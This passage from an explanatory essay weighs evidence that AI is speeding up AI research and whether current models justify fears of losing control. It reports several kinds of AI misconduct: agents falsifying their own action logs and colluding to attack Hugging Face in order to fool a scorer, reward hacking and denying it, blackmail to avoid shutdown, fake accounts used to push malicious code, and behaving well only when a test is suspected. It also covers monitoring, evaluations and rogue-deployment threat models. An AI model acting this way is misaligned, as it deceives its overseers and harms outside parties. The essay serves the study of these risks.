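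| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80%, a tentative guess |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gives results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

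The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible interpretations. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores understate how good its models are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation, had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher there told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

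METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, kept control of its conclusions and told readers where the gaps were, but it did not test the unreleased models itself. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

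The project exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

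### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR's result surprised people who study the subject professionally. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs as Zvi, was not surprised and thought the companies had been saying the same for months.

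The most serious alternative explanation came from the commenter nostalgebraist, who suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 simply because of a training method that had helped OpenAI a year earlier. On the public Epoch index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

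This would explain the late start, and it fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment about October 2026, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment. A new training method would change the slope once and leave the line roughly straight afterward, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up the research that improves AI. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's sparse data since the break look roughly straight.

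Others have suggested a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. Mowshowitz says the released models alone are consistent with that, but the unreleased ones are not, because they keep improving at the faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller than the headline figure, and part of the year's progress came from a step the company can't repeat at will.

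Another check is to compare Anthropic with its rivals. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 11, 2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the public index, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equals roughly four months' progress. Within days, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. If Anthropic alone had doubled its speed, it should be pulling ahead of OpenAI by now. Either OpenAI has accelerated as well, or much of Anthropic's extra speed went into catching up.

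### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks people have underestimated what it implies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI can double the pace of overall progress only if it speeds up researchers' labor by much more, perhaps tenfold. Each of the four steps in her reasoning relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

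She starts by accepting that overall progress has doubled entirely because of AI. This is slightly generous, since METR put AI's share at about 80%.

Cotra next separates software from hardware. A model improves because the company trains it with more compute and because its researchers find better methods, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers." If AI has not made training compute grow any faster, better methods must supply all of the extra progress. Suppose methods used to account for half of all progress, and progress is now twice as fast. If the old rate was 1, compute still contributes 0.5, so methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods used to account for two-thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3, partly to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

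Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally and that AI has not increased the supply of compute for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, progress on methods is then proportional to the square root of labor, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labor.

Finally, she accounts for discoveries getting harder. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to add more and more labor to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months the necessary speed-up is around tenfold, but calls this very uncertain.

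Cotra means that it is as if each researcher thought, read and talked ten times as fast, living through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from having the output of a team of ten, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

The result depends heavily on where the calculation starts. The table repeats the first three steps but leaves out the adjustment for harder discoveries. The figures in it are calculated with 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI and on the assumption that methods previously supplied half of all progress.

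| Overall pace compared with before | Pace due to AI | Pace of progress on methods | Speed-up of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.16 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.64 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.44 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 4.04 times | 16 times |

All four starting figures come from METR's own analyses. Squaring magnifies any error in them, so it is safer to say that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers several times over than to say it has sped them up tenfold.

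Cotra notes that her estimate agrees with what the staff say. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the history of self-reports is a reason to discount the staff's figure, and Cotra's rough calculation could easily have come out at three or fifteen.

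Her larger worry is that the process will compound. If better models keep speeding up research, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a doubling of the pace is not enough to determine *r*. As her fourth step describes, AI could speed up research once and then only maintain that pace as discoveries became harder. To find out whether the gains compound, someone would have to see whether the pace keeps rising after the first increase.

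### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate. A recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more compute and more investment in the organization. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

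Google and Anthropic both let AI write most of their code, but only Anthropic reports a faster pace. This is a problem for the view that automating coding is enough to speed up AI development. The companies use different indexes, and Google's may miss a speedup, but it is equally possible that Anthropic's picks up a change in training methods. The result is also consistent with METR's estimate, which was lower when it included other developers.

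At the end of November, however, the laboratory's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google may have changed its mind in the six weeks between the two statements, but they are compatible. If discoveries are getting harder, a company needs ever more research effort just to keep a steady pace, and AI could be supplying most of the increase. In that case, a flat trend shows that AI's help has not exceeded the added difficulty, but AI could still be helping. An executive's remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, whichever conclusion it supports.

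### Whether experiments hold the loop back

An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for its experiments to run, and large experiments need chips that have to be manufactured. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, ten times the labor with the same compute makes research only about 3.5 times as fast.

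The same rule makes an explosion harder to sustain. If *r* measures the return on labor and compute together, and the company can add only labor, the effective value is 0.55 × *r*. An *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.66, and progress slows instead of accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, *r* would have to exceed about 1.8. More efficient software eases this constraint by letting the same chips run more experiments.

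More research labor can make up for limited compute only if small experiments are good enough. If methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers have to test them near full size, and the largest models keep growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor could easily replace compute. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, each was of little use without the other. Four companies over ten years are not much data, and the period ended before AI agents did serious research.

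More recently, METR found no bottleneck in computing or data holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, counts this among the reasons to take the report seriously. But Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks. Even if there is no bottleneck at twice the old pace, one could appear at ten times the old pace. Anthropic says that chip production, electricity or the links between chips could stall progress, though it thinks this is unlikely.

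Kwa says compute is now tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year before AI adds any labor. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, the combined input would be about five times as large, though discoveries would also get harder, offsetting some of the gain. A shortage of chips would therefore slow a takeoff more than any shortage of clever AI researchers, which is one reason proposals for an international slowdown focus on hardware.

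### Tasks without an answer key

A company with all the chips it wanted could still make little progress if its AI were bad at choosing which experiments to run. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR included tasks of this kind in its capability update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update extends METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The time horizon had been doubling about every four months. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

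The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI, asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology," was not surprised, and said that understanding this properly would take much more work.

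Designing a useful evaluation is close to a research leader's daily work, so complete failure at it is good evidence that AI could not yet run a laboratory by itself, but weaker evidence about whether it could next year. On SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, models went from solving a few percent of the problems to nearly all of them in two years. Anthropic suggests that AI might eventually acquire research taste, as it has other abilities it once lacked, but says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it. Even if people still have to choose research directions, having AI do everything else speeds up research until choosing directions takes up all the available time.

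The measured trend seems sound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's measure is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how long a task they can handle today. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

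### What would change minds

If the concerned camp is right, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating. If progress is steady rather than accelerating through 2027, even as AI takes over more of the research, then discoveries are getting harder quickly enough to offset the gains from AI, and the AI Futures Project would have good reason to move its predicted dates later. Cotra's extrapolation is especially vulnerable because it ends within a year.

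Gradualists would have to reconsider if the pace doubled again at several companies without faster growth in compute. Improvement in AI's judgment should matter to them at least as much. An AI that designed evaluations METR wanted to use, or chose research directions that succeeded more often than a senior researcher's, would be doing the part of the work they most expect to stay human. Continued acceleration from software alone would most challenge the view of Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who think progress needs more compute and more contact with the world.

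Speed matters less to the industry doubters. Jensen Huang already accepts that companies practise recursive self-improvement, and he would presumably see a faster pace as good engineering and good business. He might change his mind if a laboratory followed sound procedures and still could not contain its systems. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach general intelligence, so he would have to reconsider if a language model designed a successor that overcame the limits he describes.

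Companies could get better evidence by delaying their use of a new model in research and comparing their progress during and after the delay. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. But dprkay puts the current trend at 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, so the expected progress in two weeks is about one point, less than the gap between two versions of what seems to be the same model. Over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed, it would be five to seven points, which might be enough to show whether the new model made a difference, provided the company let someone outside publish the result.

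## Whether today's AI supports the fear of losing control

Faster AI research is dangerous only if the systems it produces stop doing what people intend. Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, so both sides argue from the behavior of current models, which sometimes cheat, break rules and hide what they have done. Those who fear a loss of control see this behavior as an early form of the misalignment they predict, while doubters think engineers can find and fix it like any ordinary software fault.

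If the doubters are right, misconduct should become rarer with each stronger generation of models, even in situations developers never trained for. If the concerned camp is right, fixes will hold in familiar situations but fail in new ones, and the remaining misconduct will be harder to detect and do more damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher found when they spent six days at OpenAI studying the July break-in. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

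OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up sharing an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat.

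The agents' written reasoning contradicts Yann LeCun's statement that they had done exactly what people asked of them. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

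Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) stress that the summer's swarms chose leaders, pressured one another and made sacrifices for the group.

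The investigation also supports a less dramatic account. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to falsify a record, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The 1,200 agents on the board were also unusual. They were 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and a smaller share if it launched more. Over 90% of the agents who had already spent several hours on the board joined the attack, but many had come there to cheat. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

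An engineer could reasonably conclude that solvable tasks and better isolation would have prevented the episode. But people outside laboratories also give agents tasks that cannot be done as described, and a stronger agent would have more ways to break the rules when it got stuck. The investigation could not settle the question because its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say they noted any important redactions.

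### How often agents cheat

A single incident doesn't show how common such behavior is. In December the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The comparison measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

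| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models and that training can remove most of it. The company behind the July agents now has the lowest rates, as the doubters would expect.

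The comparison has limits, though. Gray Swan tests released models, while the main model in the July attack was internal. An average can also hide a concentrated weakness, since a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. And if cheating becomes ten times rarer while people give agents 100 times as much work, the number of incidents still rises tenfold.

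Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models it tested on hacking tasks earlier in the year cheated, which it defined as breaking an explicit rule or going beyond the permitted scope. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. AISI searched the records with another AI model, which could miss cases, so it treats its cheating rates as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because more capable models could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

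The simplest remedy is to tell models not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, checking 1,518 runs individually. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Since a few sentences of instruction prevented most of the cheating, the tendency does not look deeply rooted. But the models that kept cheating had been told plainly not to, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their behavior.

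Minor cheating supports the fear of losing control only if it leads to something worse. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it does. This doesn't necessarily follow, since many people who break speed limits would never rob a bank. But the view has some experimental support. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that result holds for the most capable models, companies have a strong reason to remove even trivial cheating from training.

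### A repair that carried over

The most encouraging experiment tested whether models would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, and some threatened to expose an engineer's affair. According to Anthropic's summary of its later research, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

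Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why AI models misbehave and compared several remedies. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

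A quite different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model learned to resist temptation even though it never had to do so in these examples. It also did better on a broader audit than models trained on near copies of the test. Stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, cutting blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

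The researchers concluded that Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. It gave the model little guidance on how to behave when acting by itself, so the model relied on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about rogue machines. Engineers had found a fault, explained it and fixed it in a way that also worked in unfamiliar situations. That is good evidence against the strong claim that developers can shape only the behavior they observe.

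The fault's history is less comforting, because safety training that had worked for chatbots stopped working when the models began to take actions, and Anthropic discovered this only afterwards. Becoming more capable than people would be a much larger change. Training against one test can also make the problem look solved when it isn't. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

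Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's improved training also did not stop a later model, Claude Mythos 5, from taking unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. It did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a hacking exercise that AISI gave it with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The model was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the figure is weak evidence of what ordinary users would see and better evidence of what training had taught the model to do without them.

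### When a model suspects a test

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and its good behavior is then weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

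A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether a model recognizes tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has bad aims. A good model passes each test 99% of the time, and a bad one that doesn't recognize the tests passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose a bad model recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. It will pass each test 95% of the time, so the same ten passes reduce the chance that the model is bad only from 10% to about 7%.

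Even a well-behaved model could suspect that it is being tested, because many tests are contrived, so suspicion alone is not a sign of bad aims. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model can still recognize a new scenario as artificial. Researchers can learn more by making tests as realistic as ordinary work and checking whether models behave worse when they no longer show signs of suspicion. If training explains the improvement in their behavior, that improvement should persist.

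A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The prompts said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside firm's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. This supports the doubters, since correcting the configuration would have prevented all four cases. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. But the search started from signs of internet access, so it could not rule out other kinds of misconduct. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

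Constructed tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The blackmail scenario gives the model a strong goal, threatens that goal and supplies compromising information. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated this as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A lasting hostile aim should not depend on a name, and it should also appear in unrelated tasks, including those with no supplied goal or threat. The experiments did not find such an aim. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that plays a villain while connected to real systems can still do real damage.

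### Low risk because of limited ability

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had previously called the risk "very low". Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grew.

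In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing.

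Doubters can fairly cite the review against anyone who says that current models are about to take over, but it gives them much less support about the next few generations. The risk is low now because models have limited ability. That protection weakens as models become more capable, which may happen quickly if AI is speeding up its own development. Alignment and safeguards would then have to keep the risk low instead.

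Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took the same view a year earlier. Posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Good behavior by today's models therefore does not refute his position, although continued good behavior in much more capable models would count against it.

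### From misconduct to takeover

To take control of the world, AI systems would have to do much more than break into a company. They would have to keep running while people tried to stop them, obtain computers and money, and eventually do without human labor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could take an early step, a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

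The July agents went further than a lone agent could, but they had obvious limits. They sometimes quarreled over shared resources and crashed their own machines. By the end of the period investigated, they had not found the general method they were seeking for fooling the scorer. Activity on the board fell sharply after many of the runs ended and Hugging Face cut off access. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that this sort of unreliability protects people from a takeover for now, but that the protection will not last because companies are working to make agents dependable.

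How far the gap must close depends partly on how often a capable system would have to misbehave. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks today's AI does roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he gives an 80% chance that the same will be true of early superintelligences. He still puts the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, because of what such systems might do in the remaining cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion, doubted that rare failures could account for so much of the risk. That depends on whether people could recover from one failure before the next, as they did in July.

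The first step toward better evidence about agents' aims would be to find out what caused the incidents that have already happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. That could take weeks or months and would require deep access. If investigators traced the July attack to a few faulty training tasks, and agents trained without those tasks behaved well on new impossible ones, the doubters' account would be much stronger. If the misconduct returned in a different form, that would greatly strengthen the concerned camp's account.

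Test scores alone will not show whether today's AI justifies the fear of losing control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI would try to undermine human control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on the usual tests. AI's ability to undermine control is easier to measure. An evaluator can give agents a copy of a company's network, let defenders try to remove them, and record how long they last. If the agents could keep running against a determined defense, limited ability would no longer be a good reason to call the risk low.

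## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Informed people draw opposite conclusions from the same rogue agents and research speedups. Surveys show how common each view is, but can't settle who is right. In the best-known survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5%. That is far below the estimates from MIRI and Paul Christiano, and far above Jensen Huang's estimate of zero.

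### What AI researchers said in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. They got 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses. Each respondent received one of three questions about catastrophe, chosen at random.

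| Event | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

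The table's median for losing control of AI is twice its median for a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently matters a lot. It mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of doing so for every *occupation* until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

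The 5% median is therefore a poor measure of the risk. It is more useful as evidence that most AI researchers did not consider the risk negligible, since the median was at least 5% for every wording of the question.

Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument for something close to a fast takeoff, in which a feedback loop leads AI to do nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything was only 10% within two years of matching them, and 60% within 30 years. These answers had barely changed since 2016. The typical researcher took the feedback loop seriously but expected it to work slowly, which is close to the gradualist view.

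However, researchers have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved such a problem within three years, which Williams cites as one reason to take superintelligence seriously.

The low response rate could have biased the results. About 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, but that share would fall to about 9% of everyone invited if all the nonrespondents disagreed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think the bias is much smaller than that. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people could have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of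 smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

So worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure by flooding the survey. But some of the people who gave that estimate could not remember ever having thought about the subject, which makes them less biased but not well informed.

### A newer panel

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the institute's monthly panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on scored questions.

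Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

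| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts therefore agree with the concerned camp that speed is dangerous. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

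These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people is far less extreme than extinction, but the definition excludes a takeover that everyone survives. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds is for a takeover within three years, so it isn't directly comparable either. Still, the median expert's answers don't suggest a danger that large or that close.

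Forecasters can expect few global catastrophes and still expect AI to do serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. All three groups answered before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's November report on Anthropic, so the estimates may be out of date.

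### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether experts and good forecasters could resolve their disagreements through debate. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The experts included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students and think-tank staff.

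Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed these forecasts in teams made up of the same type of participant, moved into mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. The organizers offered rewards for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

It made little difference. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the medians for AI.

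| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every danger, including nuclear war and disease, but the gap was widest for AI. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Some readers blamed the tournament's format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI, and thought that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who considered the recent advances hype, and so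 arrived unprepared to argue with them.

### How the forecasts scored

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, which both groups had underestimated. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual result.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
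|---|---|---|
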